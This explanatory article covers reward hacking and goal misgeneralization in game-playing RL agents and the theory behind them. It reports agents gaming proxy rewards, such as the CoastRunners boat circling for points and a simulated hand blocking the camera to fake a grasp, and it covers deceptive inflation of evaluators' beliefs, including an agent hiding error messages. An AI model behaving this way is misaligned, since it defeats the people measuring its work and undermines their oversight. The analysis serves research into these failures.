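# Proxy failures in reinforcement learning agents trained on pixels in 3D games

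## Agents that learn 3D games from the screen

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) that scores what happened, and over many repetitions comes to favor the actions that bring more reward. Video games are a common testing ground, and in 3D games such as Minecraft and Doom, researchers often give the agent only the image a human player would see on the monitor. The designers may want the agent to mine a diamond or finish a level, but they usually reward something measurable that tends to accompany that goal. A proxy failure occurs when the agent collects the reward, or follows a visual cue that accompanied it in training, without completing the task.

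Some game-playing agents act through code instead of working from images. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) describes a run in which four agents using Google's Gemini 4 Argon model defeated Minecraft's final boss, the Ender Dragon, in about 27 hours on Easy difficulty. The agents wrote 2,783 programs that controlled their characters through Mineflayer, a software library that lets code interact with the game. To collect wood, an agent that works from the screen has to find a tree in the image, walk up to it, aim, and recognize when it has the log. Such agents are also improving. After pretraining on recorded play, Gamer, which plays through keyboard and mouse, passed 34.4% and 47.9% of the milestones in two unfamiliar side quests of the game Honkai: Star Rail. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning raised those figures to 80.0% and 83.6%.

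### One step in Minecraft

VPT is a Minecraft agent that is convenient to study because OpenAI publicly released its trained weights. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (*Video PreTraining (VPT)*, 2022) first paid people to play while a recorder logged every keypress. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a model that infers a player's keypresses and mouse movements from video alone. That model labeled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, and a second network learned to imitate the labeled play. Finally, they trained this network by reinforcement learning with the single goal of obtaining a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a fresh world.

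In that last stage the agent went through the following loop twenty times per second of game time.

1. The game engine holds the state, which is the full situation inside the game: every block and creature, the agent's health, everything it carries.
2. From the state the engine draws a frame, one first-person image of 640 by 360 pixels, and the training software shrinks it to 128 by 128.
3. The policy, the learned rule that turns observations into actions, takes in the latest frames and puts out probabilities for the possible keypresses and mouse movements. The software then draws an action at random according to those probabilities. In front of a tree the draw is close to a formality: Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, found that VPT often put more than 99.99% on attacking.
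4. The engine applies the action and advances the world by a twentieth of a second.
5. If the agent has just obtained an item on the designers' list, a reward arrives. A log earned 1/8, a wooden pickaxe 1, an iron pickaxe 4 and a diamond pickaxe 8.

Learning happens between rounds of play. The quantity to raise is the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

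Here r₁ is the reward one step ahead, r₂ is the reward two steps ahead, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1 (VPT used 0.999). A second output of the network estimates the expected return from the current situation. The training algorithm adjusts the network slightly to make the actions just taken more likely in similar situations if play went better than estimated, and less likely if it went worse. After roughly 1.4 million episodes and 16.8 billion frames of this training, the agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and crafted the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%.

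The adjustment strengthens whatever behavior preceded the reward, with no reference to diamonds or pickaxes. It does this whether or not the agent earned the reward in the way the designers intended.

### What a frame leaves out

A rendered frame omits most of the state of the game. Solid objects hide whatever is behind them, so diamonds behind one layer of stone don't change the image. VPT's camera has a 70-degree field of view, the game's default, so a monster behind the agent doesn't appear. The flat image also loses depth. A small object nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels, and the agent can tell them apart only by indirect cues such as shading, movement or the usual size of objects.

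Shrinking the image from 640 by 360 pixels to 128 by 128 leaves roughly one pixel for every fourteen. Baker and colleagues picked the smaller size to save computation, after finding that it was the smallest at which the elements of the game's menus were still discernible. An animal on the far side of a valley may not be discernible at that size.

A short history of frames provides some of the information that a single frame lacks. If the agent turns away from a tree, an earlier frame still shows it, and the way objects shift between frames gives clues to their distance. But VPT's memory holds only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, while a successful run to the diamond pickaxe takes it three to ten minutes. Jucys and colleagues studied how it keeps track of its progress and found that the network drew mostly on the last three or four frames plus a few earlier key frames, such as the one in which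 a block had just broken or an achievement message had appeared. They speculate that the key frames mark the current stage of the task. The row of items at the bottom of the screen could also mark the stage, but the agent coped fairly well even when items were in parts of the inventory visible only in an open menu.

Delay widens the gap between the frame an agent sees and the state of the game when it acts, because most games keep moving while the agent computes. Luo and colleagues compared models on four public game benchmarks, once with the game paused during computation and once with it running. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a large general-purpose model, scored 17.6 with the game running, 34.5 points lower than with it paused. An early version of Gamer, with 8 billion parameters, scored 29.5 with the game running, a drop of only 4.4 points.

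Let f(s) be the recent frames that a situation s produces. If two different situations s and s′ give f(s) = f(s′), the policy must assign the same probabilities to its actions in both, because it receives only these frames. This holds even where the right action in one situation is a mistake in the other. A reward that a program computes from those frames must also be the same in both situations, even if the agent did the task in only one of them. This condition is called perceptual ambiguity, meaning that the available images do not settle which situation the agent is in or whether it has done the task.

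### SIMA 2: a bigger model behind the same screen

VPT pursues one goal in one game, whereas *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that follows instructions in many 3D games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Satisfactory. The agent is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a vision-language model, meaning one that learned from images and text together. The team trained it further on videos of human play, paired with instructions and the players' keyboard and mouse actions, and mixed in some of Gemini's original training data so that it would keep its general abilities. Most of the agent's ability to complete tasks in the games came from this extra training. Without it, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the team's automatically checked tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

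SIMA 2 receives 720p video, the current instruction, and a record of its own earlier reasoning and replies. It answers in text, which ordinary software converts into presses of 96 keyboard keys, mouse clicks and mouse movements. It has no access to the game engine's internal data. A 720p frame has about 56 times as many pixels as the image VPT works from, which helps the agent see fine detail, but it still can't see through walls or behind the camera. Its memory also remains short, because a longer history would make it respond too slowly. The SIMA Team lists robust visual understanding of complex 3D scenes among the open problems.

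The agent was trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, as VPT was. Each embodied training task consisted of a saved game situation, an instruction in words, and a verification function that checked whether the agent had succeeded. This training therefore depends on what the verification function can measure.

### Why designers pay for a substitute

Baker and colleagues gave VPT smaller rewards along the way to the diamond pickaxe, because an untrained agent rewarded only for the pickaxe would never have earned anything. Chopping a single log takes about sixty consecutive attack actions, so a policy that attacks with probability 1/2 at each step succeeds with probability 1/2⁶⁰. Even with all the smaller rewards, a policy that started from random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

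Discounting makes rare goals even harder to learn. Human players often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. With γ at 0.999, a reward that far off counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of its original value, which is too little to guide the next keypress. Baker and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the diamond pickaxe and assigned a reward to each item along the way. They capped how many of each item could earn a reward, except for diamonds and diamond pickaxes. Some of these rewards were guesses about what would help. Coal and torches were rewarded because a human player would find them useful, but the trained agent rarely placed the torches or burned the coal.

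Other goals are common but hard to measure. No formula distinguishes a house from a heap of planks, and many commercial games do not let outside software read their state. The SIMA Team could check an agent's success against ground truth from the game's own state only in research environments. Schmid and Frosio (2026), in *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, also describe the difficulty of getting access to the engine, and add that finding the right rewards and their weights usually takes laborious trial and error.

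The reward is nearly always a proxy, a measurable signal used in place of the intended goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that it is often infeasible to capture exactly what one wants from an agent, so designers use imperfect measures that are easy to take, and that this often works well. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) adds that designers also choose proxies because they are easier to optimize. VPT's rewards for individual items in Minecraft fit this second motive, since its designers could easily detect a diamond pickaxe, but the agent could not learn from that reward alone.

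This danger is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Ordinary players with more cobblestone have generally got further in the game. Training, however, searches for whatever behavior yields the most reward, and it can find behavior in which more cobblestone no longer means more progress.

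Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe metrics that improve a system at first, until further optimization becomes useless or harmful. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, often found this turning point when they trained agents on imperfect rewards across a wide range of environments. Their result concerns reinforcement learning in general rather than 3D games, but it suggests that more training won't necessarily fix the problems caused by a flawed reward.

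### Five places where an image enters training

In VPT's reinforcement learning, only the policy took images as input. The reward depended on the items the agent obtained, not on how the screen looked. A misleading image could therefore make VPT act wrongly, but could not by itself trigger a reward.

That protection disappears when the reward itself comes from the screen. A designer who cannot read the game's state can write a program that looks for pixels of a certain color or uses text-recognition software to detect a pop-up message. The SIMA Team used checks like these to evaluate SIMA 2 in commercial games, and a designer could also use them to assign rewards.

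Many tasks produce no convenient message, so a person or a vision-language model can judge the video instead. For some evaluations of SIMA 2, the team collected five independent human ratings per video because raters did not always agree. When the team let SIMA 2 practice in ASKA, a Viking survival game absent from its earlier training, a Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100 under a written rubric, with 50 as the threshold for success. The agent then learned from its own scored attempts. Schmid and Frosio use a vision-language model to annotate existing gameplay videos with human-defined rewards, then train an agent on the annotated videos.

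A novelty reward gives an agent a bonus for observations that are new to it or hard for it to predict. This encourages the agent to explore even when it seldom receives any other reward, and nobody has to judge whether it completed a task. But the bonus depends on how unfamiliar the image is, so the agent can receive it without reaching a new place.

The game itself can also be learned. A world model is a neural network that predicts what happens after each action, and an agent can train inside its predictions as if they were the game. Luo and colleagues cite Dreamer 4 as a system that trains its policy this way. The SIMA Team did something similar with Genie 3, a world model that generates photorealistic scenes and responds to keyboard and mouse input. Genie 3 produced the frames, SIMA 2 acted on them and Gemini scored the resulting video, so images entered at three of the five places. Because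 no conventional game engine produced the frames, there was no engine state to check the score against.

Two kinds of failure occur at these places, reward hacking and goal misgeneralization. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward through behavior that does not serve the intended goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as satisfying the letter of the task without solving it as desired. In goal misgeneralization, the training reward is correct, but the agent learns a different goal and pursues it competently in new situations.

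## When a substitute reward stops tracking the goal

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which most people understand the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI trained an agent on this score in 2016, assuming that it would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, and it did not finish the race. It still scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

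Sources differ on which platform CoastRunners ran on. Dharna and colleagues call it an Atari game and place it in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of Atari 2600 games, but it is missing from the list of that collection's games in the Farama Foundation's *Environments*. OpenAI's original post links the experiment to Universe, its software for training agents on ordinary computer programs. The launch announcement, *Universe* (2016), lists Atari games separately from Flash games, which were small web games, and mentions successful training on several Flash racing games. CoastRunners was probably one of these. OpenAI's post does not specify the agent's inputs, but Universe agents receive screen pixels and use a virtual keyboard and mouse, so this one almost certainly played from images.

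Universe also took the rewards for its Flash games from the screen, using a neural network to read the displayed score. If CoastRunners worked this way, images supplied both the agent's observations and its reward. The failure could occur even if the images were accurate and the score was read correctly. The boat really did hit the targets and its score really did rise, but the score was the wrong measure of success.

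Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had stood elsewhere or the track had lacked a lagoon. A designer therefore can't judge a reward without examining the environment. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward (a reward given along the way to the final outcome) that changed the best policy.

### A definition based on rankings

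Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of this kind of failure. It compares how two reward functions rank policies. Write P(π) for the average return of policy π under the proxy, and T(π) for its average return under a reward that captures the intended goal exactly. For a given environment and set of policies, the two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

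P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the score under the proxy but lowers it under the goal. As a made-up example, suppose that finishing the race in CoastRunners earns 100 points under the proxy and 1 under the goal, while circling earns 120 and 0. Circling scores higher than finishing under the proxy but lower under the goal, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

Adding a bonus of 1,000 points for crossing the line would correct this ranking. But a boat that circled for a while and then finished could still outscore one that went straight to the line, which would be another reversal if the designers want a fast finish. A proxy is unhackable only if it never reverses the true order of any two policies in the set. It may still give a good policy and a better one the same score.

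The definition leaves out goal misgeneralization, because a correct training reward has no reversed pair to find.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate how easily a reasonable-looking proxy fails with a toy household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The proxy fails when it ranks two choices of rooms in the opposite order from the owner. Suppose the owner values each room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen never produces such a reversal. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Rounding can also cause a reversal. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for every room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy gives a higher reward for the attic and bedroom together (true value 2.5)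 than for the kitchen alone (true value 3).

### Why safe proxies are so rare

These cases are safe only if the robot must either clean a room or leave it alone. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability, and consider the proxy that ignores the kitchen. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the goal. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.5, earns 0.5 on average under both. The second plan therefore scores higher under the proxy, although the owner prefers the first.

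Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every slight adjustment of that policy's action probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either be trivial, giving every policy the same return, or rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. The only exception is when the true reward is itself trivial, in which case no proxy can be hacked.

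The proof relies on visit counts. For each situation s and action a, let F(s, a) be the number of times a policy is expected to take that action in that situation, with later occasions discounted in the same way as later rewards. A reward function works like a price list. It assigns a price R(s, a) to each entry, and the policy's average return is the total bill:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a).

A policy's total reward is linear in its visit counts. If two reward functions rank policies differently and neither gives every policy the same total, some small change in the counts raises the total under one and lowers it under the other. An open set of policies leaves room for that change, so it contains two policies that the reward functions rank in opposite orders.

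Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when we consider only policies that a competent learner would produce, whether those are policies close to the best achievable return or policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given situation. It holds because both sets still allow small adjustments in every direction.

They also proved an exception for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all policies that never act at random in a finite environment. If at least two policies in such a set differ in their visit counts, they stated, then any true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which mainly concerns agents that exploit errors in learned simulators, found that the visit counts must also not all lie on a single line.

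The exception doesn't cover a choice between only finishing and circling, because two points always lie on a line. Any proxy that ranks one above the other either matches the goal's ranking or reverses it. A third option can make a useful simplification possible. Suppose the goal assigns 1 to a fast finish, 0.5 to a slow finish and 0 to circling, and the visit counts of these policies don't lie on a line. A proxy that assigns 1 to any finish treats the first two as equal and never ranks a worse policy above a better one. The correction removes only the degenerate case where the points lie on a line, and the same paper derives the main theorem again by a different method.

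### Why true performance can rise and then fall

The theorem establishes that a reversed pair exists, but training might never move from the better policy to the worse one. Karwowski and colleagues studied the path that training takes by treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. In a finite environment these points fill a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never act at random. A reward function is an arrow through this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in the arrow's direction. The angle between the proxy's arrow and the goal's arrow measures how much the two rewards disagree. At an angle of zero they rank all policies identically.

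Suppose a walker wants to get as far northeast as possible but has a compass that only shows east. The two directions are 45 degrees apart, so at first each step east is also progress northeast. After 10 meters, the walker has gained about 7.1 meters northeast. The walker then meets a fence that runs two meters south for every meter east. Following the fence 3 meters east and 6 meters south raises the eastward total to 13 meters but reduces the northeast progress to about 4.9 meters.

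In the space of policies, the faces of the solid limit how far training can move in a given direction. The agent reaches a face when the probability of some action falls to zero and can't fall further. Until then, training on a proxy less than 90 degrees from the goal also improves true performance. At the face, training can raise the proxy only by moving along the face, and that direction may lead away from the goal. An agent in CoastRunners might follow a similar course. Learning to steer would at first help it both race and hit targets, but later it could earn more points only by giving up progress around the track.

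True performance doesn't have to fall when training reaches the first constraint, or any later one. But if training always follows the steepest available path, it gains less proxy reward per unit of distance as it continues. The path turns further from the direction of the proxy reward, and the risk of moving against the true goal grows. A fall is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

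Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the fall occurred in artificial environments. These included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff along one edge, branching trees, and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. In each, they drew two random reward functions, used one as the goal, and made ten proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of the other. They then computed policies at different levels of optimization pressure, from nearly random to optimal under the proxy.

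Across 30,400 data points, true performance rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The effect was milder for agents that gave little weight to future rewards. The fall was common but not inevitable. The 19.3% rate can't serve as an estimate for real games, because the proxies in these experiments came from random mixtures, while designers choose proxies that seem related to the goal.

### When to stop training

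The same geometry yields a rule for stopping before any fall. It requires the designer to supply an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the goal. At each step, one divides the gain in proxy return by the distance moved in visit counts. Training stops once

proxy gain / distance < sin(θ) · L,

where L is the length of the proxy's arrow, and so the largest gain per unit of distance that any direction could offer.

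For the walker, L is 1, since walking due east gains one meter east per meter walked. Along the fence, the gain falls to about 0.45. With θ at 45 degrees, the threshold is about 0.71, so the rule stops the walker at the fence. A route with so little eastward gain has turned far enough from east that at least one direction within 45 degrees of east lies behind the walker, and that direction could be the true goal.

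The walker might instead have wanted to go southeast, in which case following the fence would have been excellent progress. Because the rule guards against the worst case, it sometimes stops training that would have kept improving true performance. When Karwowski and colleagues tested it on the environments above, it prevented the fall in true performance in every case, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the goal. Early stopping therefore makes most sense where avoiding a fall matters more than reaching the best result. It does not protect against a fall if the designer sets θ too low.

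### Hackable proxies that nobody hacks

The main objection to the ranking definition is that nearly every proxy counts as hackable under it. A single reversed pair of policies is enough, even if the difference is tiny or no training run would ever reach them. Skalse and colleagues raise this problem themselves. An agent learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change instead, which would score badly on dishes and very well by human values, but it won't find that policy by chance. They accept that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that in practice people had usually avoided it with some care.

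They answer that nobody can reliably predict which policies training will find. An agent controlling Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, discovered a cartwheeling movement that exceeded earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator. A proxy can also seem reliable early in training, while simple behavior serves the goal well, and lose its value only after further optimization. To show how often hacking occurs, Skalse and colleagues cite *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in which hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem doesn't predict failure, as the objection says, but these results leave little reason to assume that a hackable proxy will be harmless.

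A less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), comes closer to what designers worry about. It starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human play, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy does:

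T(best policy under the proxy) < T(reference policy).

In the CoastRunners example, suppose that human players who score more points also tend to get further around the course. Most of them try to finish, so their average under the goal is well above zero. Circling earns 0 under the goal, so the proxy still counts as hackable. If a proxy led the agent to finish slightly slower than it could but still faster than people, it would pass this test and fail the stricter one. The result also depends on what the agent is compared with. Circling is no worse than drifting at random and never finishing, so with a drifting boat as the reference, the same behavior would not count as hacking.

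### From small environments to pixels

Skalse and colleagues' theorems and Karwowski and colleagues' geometry assume a finite number of states and a policy that always has access to the current state. The number of states alone makes the stopping rule difficult to use in a 3D game. The largest random environments in the tests had 512 states and at most four actions, which gives about 2,000 visit counts, whereas Minecraft has far too many states to list. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the counts by running the policy repeatedly, but warn that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy results. They also computed policies with value iteration, which works through every state, whereas VPT's training adjusted a neural network using samples of play.

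A more fundamental obstacle is that an agent working from frames can't adjust its behavior in one situation and leave it unchanged in another that looks identical. Its possible policies therefore no longer include every slight adjustment, so the condition for the main theorem fails. The achievable visit counts may also no longer form a flat-faced solid, because averaging the counts of two policies can require different behavior in situations that look identical, which the agent can't produce. These proofs therefore don't settle whether proxies are safe for such agents, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves partially observed environments to future work.

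The ranking definition also applies to rewards computed from images, because it needs only two policies and their average returns. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode when the screen appears to show a finished house. An agent can build the house in 2,000 steps, or in 500 steps it can reach a spot where a single wall fills the view and produces the same frames. The reward is 1 either way, but with VPT's discount factor of 0.999, the discounted return from the start of the episode is about 0.14 for the house and about 0.61 for the wall. The proxy ranks the wall higher only because the agent can reach it sooner.

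## How ambiguous images mislead a reward

The program cannot distinguish the house from the wall because both produce the same frames. Researchers call this ambiguity, but they also use the word for two other problems, and a remedy for one of the three does little for the others.

Perceptual aliasing occurs when different states produce the same input. Whitehead and Ballard (1991) coined the term in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, while studying agents that attend to only a few objects at a time. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can only see forward. Whether it should back up depends on whether a battery charger is behind it, but the view ahead is the same either way. The remedy is more information, such as another viewpoint or a longer memory.

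Another kind of ambiguity arises when two visual features always occur together in training. If every training level has a red lamp above the exit, a policy that heads for the lamp behaves the same as one that heads for the exit and earns the same reward. A better camera doesn't help, because both features are already visible. The designer needs levels in which the lamp and the exit are in different places. Without such levels, the agent may learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, and a reward model trained on labeled images may learn to reward the lamp.

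Finally, a judge may not notice the difference between two images, or may not understand what it means. A missing block in the far corner of a Minecraft house may change only a few pixels. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish evaluators who lack the relevant observation from evaluators who have it but can't interpret it. Someone may read every line of a proof and still not know whether it is correct. More cameras won't help such a judge, but more time, expertise or visual aids might. *RLHS* (2025) argues that training on human feedback can go wrong wherever people are very uncertain, including about what will happen next.

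### When the agent can't tell where it is

Aliasing does different harm depending on whether it affects the agent or the judge. Whitehead and Ballard studied an agent with a correct reward. In their example, the agent moves left or right along positions numbered 0 to 6, with a goal worth 5,000 at the right-hand end. Each additional step to the goal multiplies the expected return by 0.8, so the best return is 2,048 from position 2, which is five steps away, and 4,000 from position 5, which is two steps away.

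Suppose positions 2 and 5 produce the same input. The agent can store only one value for both, so it learns an average. If it keeps moving right and passes through each position once per run, that value settles at about 2,690. Position 4 is worth only about 2,150 by the same learning rule, although it is closer to the goal than position 2. At position 3, the agent therefore prefers to step back to position 2. It then rarely reaches position 5, so the shared value falls until the agent prefers to move right again. Whitehead and Ballard found that the agent keeps switching between policies in this way and never settles on one.

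Whitehead and Ballard's agents received short strings of bits rather than pixels, but a network that estimates returns from frames has the same problem when different states produce the same frame. An agent that confuses states reaches the goal less often and earns less reward, so training favors actions that resolve the confusion. Whitehead and Ballard added actions that only redirected the agent's attention, and their modified algorithm learned to use these before it moved any blocks. It relied on a deterministic world in which every state had at least one unambiguous view. The equivalent action in a 3D game is turning the camera. If looking behind a door leads to more diamonds, and the reward counts diamonds correctly, training will favor looking.

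When the judge can't tell from the images what happened, the reward may stay high while the agent fails the task, so the designer can't detect the failure from the score. The agent also has no incentive to make the outcome clearer. If the judge mistakes some failures for successes, training favors behavior that produces more of those failures.

### The average behind an image

Consider the best that a reward computed from images can do. Let x be an image and R(s) the true reward in state s. The program must assign one number to x, and the number with the smallest average squared error is

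r(x) = Σ P(s | x, π) · R(s).

The sum runs over all states that produce x. P(s | x, π) is the probability that the game is in state s, given that image x appeared while policy π was playing. The best possible reward for an image is therefore the average true reward of the states that produce it, weighted by these probabilities, and a judge who misreads the image will do worse.

This average depends on the policy. If a new policy usually reaches the same image by a different route, the correct average changes.

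Suppose a designer wants a simulated hand to grasp an object and has one fixed camera. A real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0. Early in training, 90% of the images in which the hand overlaps the object come from real grasps, so the designer gives every image with an overlap a reward of 0.9 and all other images 0.

Attempts to grasp the object succeed 30% of the time, so they earn 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 on average. Moving the hand between the camera and the object produces the overlap in 95% of attempts and earns 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The 90% figure implies that the hand at first blocks the view in only about one attempt in thirty, perhaps by accident, but training then makes blocking more common.

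| Attempts that block the view | Overlap images with a real grasp | Average reward per attempt | Real grasps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 24% | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 3% | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.86 | 0 |

At the start, the average reward equals the true success rate, so a designer who tested the reward on the early data would have found nothing wrong with it. By the end, the average reward has nearly tripled, but the hand never grasps anything.

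Recalculating the average during training doesn't solve the problem. When half the attempts block the view, the correct reward for an overlap is 0.24. Blocking then yields 0.228 on average, and trying to grasp yields 0.072. Blocking yields more at any positive reward because it produces the image more reliably. Repeated corrections can only drive the reward toward zero, where the agent no longer learns anything from the image.

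The designer would get the ranking right by comparing whole policies, each with its own average reward for an overlap. If the hand always tries to grasp, every overlap is a real grasp, so the correct reward for an overlap is 1 and the average return is 0.3. If the hand always blocks the view, the correct reward and the return are both 0. Ordinary training doesn't make this comparison because it holds the reward fixed while comparing actions.

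A second camera, placed to the side, can reverse the ranking of grasping and faking. Suppose the designer gives a reward only when both views show contact, and a hand that isn't holding the object appears to touch it in both views in 5% of attempts. With the early mix of behavior, more than 99% of the cases where both views show contact are real grasps, so the reward is about 0.99. Trying to grasp now yields about 0.30 on average, and faking about 0.05.

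The extra camera helps because it makes faking a grasp succeed less often than actually grasping. If real grasps succeeded in only 2% of attempts, faking would still earn more reward, even with both cameras, so difficult tasks are especially prone to this error. During training, the agent might also find a pose that looks like a grasp from both cameras more than 5% of the time.

### The hand in front of the object

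In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents that had no access to a hand-written reward. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. A reward model, a network trained to predict these choices, then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. An evaluator taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by making about 900 choices in under an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

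On a grasping task, a simulated robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that it "only appeared to be grasping it." Dharna and colleagues attribute the failure to the evaluators seeing the scene from only one viewpoint. Without depth information, a hand in front of an object can look much like one grasping it.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. It is unclear from the post whether the original clips of real and fake grasps were indistinguishable or differed in ways that people missed, but the lines would help in either case. More comparisons of the original clips would not have helped much, because the same evaluators would probably have made the same mistake. The method also might not have collected those comparisons, because it collected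 feedback mainly where the reward model was most uncertain, and consistently wrong feedback can make a model confident.

This was a robotics simulation, not a 3D game, and OpenAI published no figures on how often the hand only appeared to grasp the object. Still, it is a clear case of an agent exploiting a flat view of a 3D scene. Agents in games have similar opportunities whenever a person or a vision-language model judges success from a single viewpoint.

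### A theory of evaluators with a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what training on human feedback does when evaluators can't see everything. Its main theorem relies on four assumptions.

1. The policy has access to the full state, while the evaluator receives only observations, such as a video or a log. The same state always produces the same observation.
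2. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened, which assigns a probability to each possible course of events. This belief depends on the observations but not on the policy that produced them.
3. The evaluator compares two episodes by the true return they would have on average under that belief. If the difference is d, the evaluator prefers the better-looking episode with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β measures how consistently the evaluator chooses.
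4. The training program treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen the full state, and it receives unlimited comparisons.

Under these premises, training favors the policy whose episodes look best on average. Let P(π) be the average return that the evaluator believes policy π achieves, and T(π) the average return it really achieves. P serves as the proxy here. Lang and colleagues also separate two kinds of error. E⁺(π) is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates an episode, and E⁻(π) the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates one. Episodes without the relevant error count as zero. It follows that

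P(π) − T(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher P, meaning that it looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. It shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower T, meaning that the evaluator underestimates it less but it achieves less. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. In Minecraft, an agent might walk around its finished shelter to show the evaluator every wall, and run out of daylight before it finds food.

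The theorem takes the truly best policy as the reference. If the reference doesn't look best, and the policy that looks best isn't truly best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because it has a higher P and a lower T than the reference, so its P − T is larger. By the equation, that can happen only if its E⁺ is higher or its E⁻ is lower.

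Apply this to the hand, with an evaluator who always believes that an overlap has a 90% chance of being a real grasp.

| Policy | True return T | Apparent return P | Overestimation E⁺ | Underestimation E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tries to grasp | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Always blocks the view | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0 |

Blocking the view is plainly deceptive inflation. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because E⁻ falls from 0.03 to 0 and the true return falls too. That label fits poorly, since the hand provides no useful information, but the definition depends only on those two averages and not on whether the agent gave up performance to inform anyone.

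Under the definition Lang and colleagues adopt, a system is deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This doesn't require intent, so the hand can be deceptive without any awareness that it is being watched.

The experiments used very small software-installation tasks and a simulated evaluator. In one, the agent could hide error messages. It hid them when the evaluator was too trusting about missing messages, and stopped at the level of suspicion the theory predicted. These results support the calculations but provide no evidence about how often real people would be fooled.

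### How much depends on the evaluator's beliefs

The premise most open to dispute is that the evaluator's belief doesn't change with the policy. Lang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knows the exact policy, understands the environment and reasons perfectly, then P(π) equals T(π) for every policy. This is the policy-by-policy averaging from the hand example, where an evaluator who knows that the hand always blocks the view gives an overlap no credit. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic, and a neural network's policy is hard to know exactly.

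Real evaluators probably fall somewhere in between. Someone who has once seen the trick from the side will trust the front view less. But general suspicion doesn't reverse the ranking. If the evaluator lowers the credit for an overlap from 0.9 to 0.1, blocking still earns more than trying to grasp (0.095 versus 0.03). Too much suspicion can also encourage overjustification, because the agent then gains more by proving what it has done.

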